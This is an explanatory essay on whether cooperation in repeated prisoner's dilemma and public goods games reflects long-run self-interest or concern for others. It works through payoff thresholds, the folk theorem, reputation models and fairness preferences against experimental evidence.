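# Cooperation in repeated games: long-run self-interest or concern for others

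## Why the same move can come from two motives

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what the others did before. People often cooperate in such games, and there are two leading explanations. Even a wholly selfish player may cooperate, because a partner who does well today is more likely to cooperate tomorrow. Or a player may care about the partner or about fairness, and would keep cooperating even with nothing left to gain.

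In *Social Preferences*, a broad survey of the evidence, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have some sort of concern for others. In another broad survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) find that the main motive for cooperation in repeated games appears to be its effect on the partner's later choices. These conclusions can both be right, because a person who cares about others may still cooperate with a particular partner for the sake of later earnings. To tell which motive is at work in a given case, one has to know what each would lead a player to do.

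### The game and its endings

Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. All the worked examples take their payoffs, which were paid in euros, from *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2025). Each cell gives the player's payoff first and the partner's second.

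| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 15, 15 | 0, 25 |
| Player defects | 25, 0 | 10, 10 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does: 25 instead of 15 if the partner cooperates, and 10 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they earn 10 each, when they could have earned 15 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because it earns them a combined 25 per round instead of 30.

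The public goods game extends this conflict to groups. Each member decides how much to put into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the total and splits it evenly among everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes the maximum, but each individual does better by contributing nothing, whatever the others do (Wardil, Silva and da Silva, 2019, *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments*).

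A round is one play of the underlying game, and a match (economists often say "supergame") is all the rounds a player has with one partner. How selfish players behave depends heavily on how the match ends. Suppose both players know it will last five rounds. A selfish player defects in the fifth because there are no later rounds for that choice to affect. If both players are selfish, and each knows this of the other, nothing they do in the fourth round can change the fifth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the fourth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it rules out cooperation between two such players.

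Experimenters let a random device end the match so that players never know they are in the last round. In the standard method, as Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe it, the match continues after every round with a fixed and known probability, called the continuation probability and written δ. The expected length of a match is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 2.5 rounds at δ = 0.6 and 5 rounds at δ = 0.8. Single matches vary widely. In the sessions that Kölle and colleagues ran at 0.8, the shortest lasted one round and the longest 24. Since the match could always continue, players who defect may reduce their later payoffs, and with the payoffs above, mutual cooperation can be worthwhile for two selfish players once δ reaches about 0.67.

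A higher δ also means more rounds on average, and people might cooperate more simply because the match is longer. To check this, Dal Bó (2005) compared random endings with known endings and found significantly more cooperation when the ending was random. So players respond to the possibility that the match will continue, but as the next examples show, we can't yet infer why from this result.

### What the two motives are

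Self-interest here means caring only about one's own total payoff over the match, so a self-interested player may give up 10 now to earn more in later rounds. A player with other-regarding preferences cares about other people's payoffs, intentions or relative standing for their own sake. Fehr and Charness include among these preferences views about how money should be distributed, the wish to return kindness or unkindness, aversion to guilt, and concern for one's image, both to oneself and to others. Concern for image is a borderline case, because a good reputation can also be worth money.

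A second pair of terms describes particular acts of cooperation. Cooperation is strategic if it is chosen for its effect on the partner's later behaviour, and intrinsic if it persists when it can bring no later benefit. The two pairs do not match exactly, since someone with strong other-regarding preferences can still cooperate strategically.

Intrinsic cooperation is also seldom unconditional. Before their repeated game, Kölle and colleagues had participants play a single prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and asked them what they would do as second mover after each possible first move. About 44% would cooperate if the first mover cooperated, but only 7% would cooperate if the first mover defected. Most of those who returned cooperation were therefore conditional cooperators, players who cooperate if the other does. To an observer, their behavior looks very similar to that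 of a calculating player who rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

### Five rounds, two readings

Take a match with a random ending and δ = 0.8, and suppose that it happens to stop after five rounds.

| Round | Player | Partner | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 25 |
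| 4 | Defects | Defects | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | 10 | 10 |

The player may be selfish and patient. She follows grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the first defection and defecting in every round after it, and she expects her partner to do the same. At δ = 0.8, earning 15 every round is worth more to her than earning 25 once and 10 in every later round, so she cooperates. When her partner defects in round 3, she no longer expects him to cooperate, and defecting is her best reply from then on.

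She may equally be a conditional cooperator who thinks it wrong to exploit someone who treats her well. She cooperates in the first three rounds because she expects him to cooperate too. After round 3 she expects him to defect, and she is not willing to be the only one who cooperates. The moves in all five rounds and the totals of 50 and 75 are the same under both accounts, so we can't tell from the table which one is true.

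The endgame effect, the drop in cooperation when the last round is known or near, can come from selfish players or from well-disposed players who expect selfishness. Suppose the experimenter announces that round 5 is the last, and a player defects in it although her partner has cooperated throughout. She may have been cooperating for gain. But as Reuben and Suetens (2011) point out in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, a conditional cooperator will also defect in the last round if she expects her partner to defect. They therefore let one player choose a reply to cooperation in the last round, so that her choice doesn't depend on what she expects her partner to do.

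Players, like researchers, have difficulty telling which motive is behind a cooperative move. *You always meet twice* describes an experiment in which the same pairs played a trust game twice. In this game, one person hands over money and the other decides whether to reciprocate. Some participants knew from the start that they would meet again, while others did not expect to. Participants anticipated that people who expected a second meeting would have a selfish reason to behave well in the first, and they rewarded good behaviour that could not have had that reason.

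In a handbook chapter on concern for others, Fehr and Schmidt infer such concern when people depart from the self-interested choice. The inference works well in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where self-interest requires defection. Cooperation in the match above doesn't support the same inference, because at δ = 0.8 it may itself be the self-interested choice.

### Paying to do harm

Harmful moves are ambiguous too. Suppose that after each round of the same match, either player can also pay some of her own earnings to reduce the other's by twice as much. In round 3, the player earns 0 and her partner earns 25. She then pays 5, and he loses 10.

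This may be an investment. If the two would otherwise defect for the rest of the match, each round of restored cooperation is worth an extra 5 to her. At δ = 0.8 she can expect four more rounds, so restoring cooperation for the rest of the match would be worth 20 on average, and she gives up 5 to attempt it. A purely selfish player should therefore make the attempt if she believes it raises the chance of restoring cooperation by more than a quarter.

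Or she may simply want him to suffer for what he did, in which case the loss of 10 is her goal and is worth what she gives up, even if no further rounds follow. A third possibility is spite, the wish that another be worse off for its own sake, whether or not he deserves it. All three motives can produce the same recorded move.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated the wish to teach from the wish to hurt by hiding the punishment in some games. In their experiment, 111 men each played 54 one-shot games in which a trustee had received money from others and returned half, a quarter or none of it. The participant could then pay to cut the trustee's earnings, at a rate of one to two. In some games the trustee would learn of the punishment. In the others he would never be told, and he knew too little about the sums involved to work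 it out from his final payoff.

Participants punished trustees more heavily for returning nothing than for returning a fairer amount, even when the punishment was secret and so could not teach the trustee anything. They punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, so the wish to teach mattered as well. Some of the secret punishment could still have come from spite or from dislike of unequal earnings. To check, Crockett and colleagues included games in which a computer chose how much the trustee returned. Participants spent less on secret punishment in these games than when the trustee had made the same choice, a difference that neither spite nor dislike of unequal earnings would predict.

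When asked for their reasons, the same participants described them rather differently. They rated deterrence at 3.06 on a five-point scale and retribution at only 1.75, and their retribution ratings did not correlate with how much they spent on secret punishment. This is a reason for caution about a survey cited by Dal Bó and Fréchette, in which most players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma said their main motivation was to earn the most points in the long run.

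### Where the predictions part

The difference between the two motives matters in practice because they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Once the players know that a round is the last, a strategic cooperator defects to get 25 instead of 15, and a punisher who wanted only to teach this partner stops punishing. An intrinsic cooperator who is confident of her partner continues to cooperate, and a punisher who wants to hurt the partner continues to punish. Secrecy has a similar effect, since a move that nobody will ever discover cannot influence anyone. An institution that relies on repeated contact to keep people honest will therefore fail at the last meeting if their honesty was strategic. Crockett and colleagues warn that people who enjoy punishing may persist in it when it no longer does any good.

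Pairing a player with a stranger who knows nothing of the player's past also removes the strategic reason to cooperate, but the result is harder to interpret. Cooperation usually falls when players change partners every round. Reuben and Suetens note that the same would happen if conditional cooperators expected less cooperation from strangers.

Changing a payoff can also separate the motives. Raising the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 25 to 29 raises the continuation probability that selfish cooperation requires from about 0.67 to 0.74. At δ = 0.7, two selfish players can then no longer sustain cooperation, while a player who cares about her partner stops cooperating only if the extra 4 outweighs her concern. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the threshold.

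The same questions arise for AI systems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that only some models keep cooperating in the last of ten rounds, and argues that only cooperation valued as an end in itself is safe from exploitation in that round. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cautions that a cooperation rate measured with a single set of payoffs may not be a stable property of the model.

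### Mistakes, habits and the order of work

Some cooperation may come from neither motive, since players, especially beginners, often do not understand what the game rewards. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from experiments to estimate first-round cooperation at continuation probabilities of 0.105 and 0.895. In a player's first match, the estimates are 49% at the lower probability and 62% at the higher one. By the fifteenth match, they are 20% and 81%. Much of the early cooperation at the lower probability thus disappears with practice. We would expect this decline if players had cooperated by mistake, but also if they were conditional cooperators who had met too many defectors.

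The same dispute arises in research on the public goods game, where contributions tend to decline over time. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, observe that experimenters have typically shown participants both their groupmates' decisions and their own payoffs, so disappointed cooperators and confused players who are learning look alike. When they separated the two kinds of information, they concluded that learning mattered more. Researchers also disagree about how many players are confused. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, criticise a study that had put the share at 4% or less; in one of its two experiments, 74% of participants answered a further question about the game wrongly after passing the initial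 quiz.

One way to isolate mistakes is to replace the other player with a robot. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots that the players knew were following grim trigger. Nobody on the other side benefits from cooperation, and the player knows how the robot will respond. If a player cooperates when the continuation probability is too low for cooperation to earn more than defection, neither kindness to the opponent nor hope of a return is a plausible explanation.

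Habit is harder to exclude. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which players could choose how far to cooperate. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, they reported that a substantial group cooperated exactly halfway, however large the benefit was relative to the cost. Standard models of concern for others do not easily explain this, but a rule of thumb might. Habit may also explain secret punishment. *Does suffering suffice?* raises the possibility that people punish out of an ingrained concern for their reputation, even when it is not at stake.

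To identify a player's motive, a researcher first works out what a self-interested player and a player who cares about others would each do in the game, because a test can't distinguish them if both would make the same move. The researcher then decides whether to classify a single act of cooperation, a strategy such as grim trigger, or the motive behind it. The next step is to change the ending, the secrecy, the partner or the stakes at a point where the predictions differ, and to check that the players understood the game. It is reasonable to name a motive only after these steps, and one motive may not be enough to explain the behavior. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with repeated matches of known length and concluded that neither altruism nor reputation building alone could explain what their participants did.

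## Working out what a purely self-interested player would do

A self-interested player's best strategy in a repeated game depends on the payoffs, the continuation probability and what she expects her partner to do. The calculation is easiest if she is certain that he follows grim trigger, which means he will never cooperate again after she defects.

### When cooperation pays

Economists label the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. In the game used here, a player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff, which is 25, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, which is 0. If both cooperate, each player gets R, the reward, which is 15. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment, which is 10.

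If the player always cooperates, she earns R in every round. A match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so her expected total is R/(1 − δ). If she defects from the start, she earns T once and P in every later round. There are δ/(1 − δ) later rounds on average, so this total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

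δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs here, the right-hand side is 10/15, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.8, which is above this threshold, the player can expect 5 × 15 = 75 from cooperating and 25 + 4 × 10 = 65 from defecting, so she should cooperate. At δ = 0.6, which is below it, the totals are 37.5 and 40, so she should defect.

She gains nothing by waiting to defect later. The match is as likely to continue after round 10 as after round 1, so the comparison is the same in every round. Her partner's threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect for good, and the best reply is to defect too. Two players who follow grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium, meaning neither can earn more by changing strategy alone. Because this holds even after a defection, game theorists call the equilibrium subgame perfect. As Dal Bó and Fréchette explain,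 grim trigger is the strongest possible punishment for defecting. If δ is too low for grim trigger to deter a selfish player, no other strategy will sustain mutual cooperation either.

### The folk theorem

When δ is above 0.67, cooperating can be in a player's self-interest, but it isn't always. A player who expects her partner to defect in every round should do the same, however likely the match is to continue. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium even at δ = 0.99.

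There are many other equilibria. For example, two players at δ = 0.8 could take turns exploiting each other, with both defecting for good if either departs from the pattern. The player exploited first can expect to earn about 55.6 over the match, and the other about 69.4. If the first player refuses to be exploited, she can expect only 50, because she earns 10 per round from then on, so she does better by accepting her turn. Selfish players at δ = 0.8 can therefore cooperate throughout, defect throughout or alternate.

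The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew versions of it before anyone had published one. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong form of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Suppose a two-player game can produce a pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the other could hold her down to. Some equilibrium then yields that pair if the players are patient enough, meaning that δ is close enough to 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can hold her partner down to 10 per round by always defecting, so sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of averages above 10. The split may be very unequal. If two players cooperate in three rounds out of four and one exploits the other in the fourth, they average 17.5 and 11.25. The exploited player still does better than under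 mutual defection, so she will accept this if she is patient enough.

This generality makes self-interest hard to test. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". At δ = 0.8, neither cooperation nor defection would let a researcher reject self-interest. Predicting what self-interested players will do requires a further assumption about what they expect of each other.

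### Allowing for doubt about the partner

In practice a player rarely knows her partner's strategy. In a stricter test, she assumes that he is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect in every round. If grim trigger is still her better choice, game theorists say that cooperation is risk dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the idea for simpler games, and later researchers applied it to repeated games by considering only these two strategies.

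Against a partner who always defects, a player who follows grim trigger earns S in the first round and P afterwards, while one who defects from the start earns P throughout. Grim trigger therefore costs her P − S, or 10, whatever the value of δ. Against a partner who follows grim trigger, it earns her more than defecting does once δ exceeds 0.67, and the advantage grows with δ. With even odds, the gain must be at least as large as the loss, which gives

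δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

Here that is 20/25, or 0.8. At 0.8, grim trigger earns 75 against a grim-trigger partner and 40 against a constant defector, an average of 57.5. Defecting from the start earns 65 and 50 against the same two partners, which also averages 57.5.

The same totals show how confident she must be at other continuation probabilities. Each cell in the two middle columns lists her expected total from grim trigger, then from constant defection.

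| δ | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always defects | Chance of grim trigger needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37.5, 40 | 15, 25 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.75 | 60, 55 | 30, 40 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 75, 65 | 40, 50 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 150, 115 | 90, 100 | 22% |

The sucker's payoff, S, affects only the stricter test. If S fell from 0 to −10, the threshold for the first test would stay at 0.67, because two players who trust each other never receive S. The threshold for the stricter test would rise to 0.86. So if people cooperate less when S is lower, doubts about their partners could explain the drop, even if they care about others just as much.

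### A known last round

When both players know which round is the last, backward induction rules out cooperation between selfish players, as the five-round example showed. The full argument requires their selfishness to be common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. To defect in round 4, a player must be sure that her partner will defect in round 5 whatever she does, so she must know that he is selfish. To defect in round 3, she must be sure that he will defect in round 4 whatever she does, so she must also know that he knows she is selfish. Each earlier round requires another layer of knowledge about each other.

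If the backward induction argument holds, selfish players should defect in round 1 whatever the payoffs and however long the match, even if it lasts 500 rounds. People in experiments often cooperate instead. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, reviews several explanations of this "backward induction paradox". Players may care about each other. They may also treat the experiment as part of their everyday lives, where there is no known last round and a reputation can be worth having.

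*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that selfish players may cooperate if there is a small chance that one of them is not a calculating player. In the paper's main model, one player thinks her partner may be someone who can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

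With the payoffs used here, a small chance can be enough. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her partner plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise assumes the worst, that he is selfish and will defect from the start. She can cooperate until he defects, or until the last round, when she defects herself. Compared with always defecting, this leaves her 10 worse off in total if he defects from the start, and 5 better off for each round after the first if he plays tit-for-tat. A nine-in-ten chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 9, and a one-in-ten chance of gaining 5 per round is worth 0.5 per round, so this strategy is worthwhile in any match longer than 19 rounds.

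A selfish partner can work this out too. If he defects, she learns that he is not the tit-for-tat type, and both then defect until the end. He gains 10 once and gives up 5 in each later round when they would have cooperated. While many rounds remain, he does better to play tit-for-tat himself and keep her unsure of his type. Both players therefore cooperate early in the match and defect near the end.

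Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the match. With the payoffs here and a one-in-ten chance of tit-for-tat, their proof rules out defection only while more than 143 rounds remain, and only in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on. They acknowledge that the true number can be far below this limit. In one of their examples, where tit-for-tat is almost certain, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although they expect it only in the last one.

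Cooperation can survive even if both players know that neither is a tit-for-tat type, as long as this is not common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

In a second model by Kreps and colleagues, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. In one equilibrium, selfish players cooperate until the last few rounds, but in others they do not. The cooperative equilibrium makes the question of motive even harder, because a selfish player's reason for cooperating is selfish but depends on her belief that other people may not be.

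Reputation does not remove the problem of many equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that almost any outcome allowed by the folk theorem can also arise in a long match of known length, if there is a tiny probability that a player is of the right unusual type. A researcher who uses reputation to explain cooperation must therefore say which unusual type players think they might face, and why.

### How closely people follow the benchmarks

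Dal Bó designed the experiment in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* so that its results could contradict the theory. Participants met each partner in only one match, and the pairings ensured that nothing a player did could affect how her later partners behaved. The cooperation rate was 9% in games played once and 38% when the continuation probability, δ, was 0.75. Dal Bó also used two very similar sets of payoffs for which the theory predicts different behaviour at δ = 0.5. By the grim-trigger formula, mutual cooperation requires a δ of about 0.45 with the first set and about 0.54 with the second. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes with the first set and in less than 3% with the second.

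Participants also estimated the length of a match fairly accurately. When Dal Bó asked them for the expected number of rounds, their average guesses were 1.96 at δ = 0.5 and 3.81 at δ = 0.75, where the correct answers are 2 and 4.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people learn to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. They had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 matches each, with new partners drawn at random. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. Each session used one value of R and one continuation probability. The table gives the two thresholds and the share of first-round choices that were cooperative, as reported in the working-paper version (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007).

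| R | δ | Threshold with a grim-trigger partner | Threshold with even odds | Cooperation in first match | Cooperation across all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 54% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57% | 39% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57% | 85% |

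In the first match, cooperation followed the thresholds only loosely. With R = 40, people even cooperated less at the higher continuation probability. The pattern is much clearer across all matches. With R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in matches that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5% in matches that began between rounds 111 and 120.

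Where δ passed the first threshold but not the second, cooperation was an equilibrium, but people cooperated in only 26% of first rounds in one treatment and 19% in the other. Even when δ passed both thresholds, the rate was only 39% with R = 48 and δ = 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation may have to be an equilibrium for experienced players to cooperate, but that this is not sufficient, even when cooperation is also risk dominant. Cooperation rates were high only when both the reward and the continuation probability were high enough.

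Their later survey supports this with far more data, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 papers. These are the average rates of first-round cooperation.

| Match | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| 7th | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| 15th | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

Most of the change with experience comes from people who stop cooperating where it does not benefit them. In treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, Dal Bó and Fréchette found cooperation rates similar to those in games played once. Rates also varied widely around the averages. In one treatment, δ was 0.8 and the payoffs put the stricter threshold at only 0.67, but 44% cooperated in the first round of the seventh match.

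Two of the experiments in the survey used payoffs equivalent to those of the game used here, with the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector each twice the difference between R and P. An estimated 64% of players always defected at δ = 0.75, which is between the two thresholds, compared with 18% at δ = 0.875, which is above both. The figures come from different studies, so δ may not account for the whole drop, but the drop is in the direction the stricter test implies.

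Experience seems to affect cooperation partly through what people learn about others. In the pooled data, a player whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next match, usually with someone new. Players were also about 6 points more likely to do so after a 15-round match than after a 5-round one. A selfish player has reason to respond to a partner's cooperation, because meeting cooperators suggests that they are more common. Responding to the length of the last match is harder to justify, since it doesn't help predict the length of the next when δ is known.

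Playing against a robot removes doubt about the partner, so only the first threshold matters. Even then, people do not follow it perfectly. In the robot experiment described earlier, Duffy and colleagues found that cognitive differences predicted how close people came to the best strategy, while other personal differences were associated with a persistent bias towards cooperation. Some of what looks like kindness towards human partners may therefore be a general tendency to cooperate with any partner, human or not.

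The evidence on matches of known length is more mixed. In Dal Bó's experiment, cooperation in the final round was about as rare as in games played once. Cooperation rates began above 20%, but players learned to defect as they gained experience, as backward induction predicts. In the earlier ten-round experiments he reviews, however, people cooperated often in the early rounds and less towards the end, which looks more like the reputation model. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested that model directly and judged that it predicted behaviour well.

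Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one in a meta-analysis, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They found that the parameters of the game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start, which should not happen if players reason backward from the last round. They describe the evidence on whether cooperation declines with experience in such games as inconclusive.

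A random ending does not always raise cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a public goods experiment in which contributions were no higher with a random ending than with a known one, although they fell more from the first round to the last when the ending was known.

### Why a good fit does not settle the motive

Suppose that experienced players mostly defect at δ = 0.6 and mostly cooperate at δ = 0.9. This doesn't show that they are selfish. Selfish players who were moderately optimistic about their partners would behave this way, but so would a conditional cooperator who thinks that most other people are selfish. She expects her partner to defect at δ = 0.6 and cooperate at δ = 0.9, and she does the same. She responds to δ because she expects other people to, even though her own later earnings play no part in her decision.

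Experience would also change her behaviour in the same way as a selfish player's, so the 12-point effect of a previous partner's choice is consistent with either motive.

When a player's choices don't fit the self-interested prediction, the reason is just as hard to identify. A player who defects at δ = 0.75 may be selfish and think the chance that her partner follows grim trigger is below two in three. Or she may care about her partner but refuse to be exploited. A player who cooperates at δ = 0.6 gives up only 2.5 on average if her partner follows grim trigger, so a little goodwill or a small mistake would explain her choice. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know what the player expected her partner to do, which can't be inferred from the moves alone.

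## Working out what a player who cares about others would do

To predict what a player who cares about others will do, economists replace the money in each cell of the payoff table with a utility, a number for how much she values that outcome. They then look for her best strategy as they would for a selfish player. The prediction depends on what she cares about, which may be her partner's payoff, the gap between their payoffs or his intentions.

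### Altruism and spite

In the simplest model, a player adds her partner's payoff to her own after multiplying it by a weight, w:

U = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

A selfish player has a w of 0, an altruistic player has a positive w, and a spiteful player has a negative w. At w = 0.2, a player values a euro for her partner as much as 20 cents for herself. At w = −0.2, she would give up 20 cents to stop him getting the euro.

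In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 10 and raises her partner's by 15, whatever the partner does. In a single round she therefore prefers to cooperate if 15w is more than 10, which means w is above 2/3. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning that it is her better choice whatever she expects her partner to do. If w is below 2/3, defection is dominant.

### Inequity aversion

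An inequity-averse player compares her payoff with her partner's. The standard model comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people often behave fairly in bargaining but selfishly in competitive markets. For two players, the utility is

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead).

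At most one of the two gaps is above zero in any outcome. Fehr and Schmidt call α the loss from disadvantageous inequality and β the loss from advantageous inequality, while others call them envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which they consider implausible. They believe some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but they leave out this possibility because such people have almost no effect on the equilibria of the experiments they study.

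This table gives the player's utility in the running game under both models. The last column uses α = 1.2 and β = 0.5. These are the median estimates from an earlier experiment, and *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) used them for its predictions.

| Outcome | Money (hers, his) | Weight w | w = 0.7 | w = −0.2 | Inequity aversion | α = 1.2, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
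| Both cooperate | 15, 15 | 15 + 15w | 25.5 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Only she cooperates | 0, 25 | 25w | 17.5 | −5 | −25α | −30 |
| Only she defects | 25, 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 − 25β | 12.5 |
| Both defect | 10, 10 | 10 + 10w | 17 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

If her partner cooperates, an inequity-averse player prefers to cooperate once β reaches 0.4, because guilt then outweighs the extra 10 she could earn by defecting. If he defects, she always prefers to defect, because cooperating would earn her less and leave her behind him. When both players have a β above 0.4 and know this about each other, a single round has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Kölle and colleagues note that such players can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability.

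They may still fail to cooperate, because each will cooperate only if she is confident enough that the other will. With the median values, cooperating gains her 2.5 if he cooperates and loses her 40 if he defects, so in a single round she needs to be at least 94% sure that he will cooperate. A fair-minded player who is only 90% sure will defect, as a selfish player would.

### Reciprocity and principle

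Reciprocity is the wish to help people who are kind and hurt people who are unkind. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, which Fehr and Schmidt summarise, a player judges how kind an action is by the intention behind it, and she judges the intention by how fairly the action divides the payoffs. Suppose her partner expects her to cooperate. If he cooperates too, he gives up 10 so that she gets 15 instead of 0, which is kind. Defecting would be unkind, because he would gain 10 by making her lose 15. In David Levine's 1998 model, the weight a player puts on another person's payoff depends on how altruistic or spiteful that person seems.

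As a rough illustration in the running game, suppose that w is 0.7 towards a partner she thinks kind and −0.2 towards one she thinks unkind. She then cooperates with a cooperator, because cooperating is worth 25.5 to her and defecting 25. She defects on a defector, because defecting is worth 8 and cooperating −5. A strongly inequity-averse player would make the same moves. The two players differ when an unequal outcome is nobody's fault, because only the inequity-averse player minds it.

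The size of the stakes also matters in Rabin's model. Dividing every payoff by ten does not change the cut-offs of 2/3 for w and 0.4 for β, but in *Fairness in Repeated Games*, concern for others influences people most when little money is at stake. Players in a match of known length can therefore cooperate in every round, including the last, if each round is worth little, even when the whole match is worth a lot.

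A player can also cooperate on principle. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) describes a "moralist" who gives some weight to what she would earn if her partner made the same move as she did. In the running game, a moralist cooperates in a single round once that weight passes 2/3, just like an altruist, so intrinsic cooperation does not prove that a player cares about her partner.

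### How concern shifts the threshold

Most people who care about others may do so too weakly to cooperate in a single round. Their concern still matters in a repeated game, because it changes how long a match must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. Replacing the money in the grim-trigger formula with utilities gives

δ ≥ (10 − 15w)/(15 − 10w) for a weight on the partner's payoff, and

δ ≥ (10 − 25β)/(15 − 25β) for inequity aversion.

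Both give the selfish threshold of 0.67 when the player doesn't care about her partner. The table also gives the stricter threshold, which assumes even odds about the partner's strategy.

| Player | Threshold with a grim-trigger partner | Threshold with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Altruistic, w = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Altruistic, w = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Spiteful, w = −0.2 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
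| Inequity averse, α = 0.2, β = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Inequity averse, α = 0.6, β = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, describe fairness as a "substitute" for patience. Their discount factor, which measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one, plays the same role as δ here. A fair-minded player gains less from exploiting her partner, so smaller future gains are enough to stop her. With β = 0.2, defecting on a cooperator is worth 20 to her instead of 25. This halves the temptation from 10 to 5, so a match needs to last only two rounds on average, instead of three, for cooperation to be worthwhile.

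Concern for others and concern for the future can together support cooperation when neither would be enough alone. A player with w = 0.2 defects in a single round, but at δ = 0.6 she cooperates if she trusts her partner, while a selfish player defects. Her cooperation is strategic, since she would stop if it had no effect on her partner's later moves, but it also depends on her altruism. If a player who understood the game cooperated at δ = 0.6, a researcher can reject pure self-interest but cannot conclude that she would cooperate with nothing to gain.

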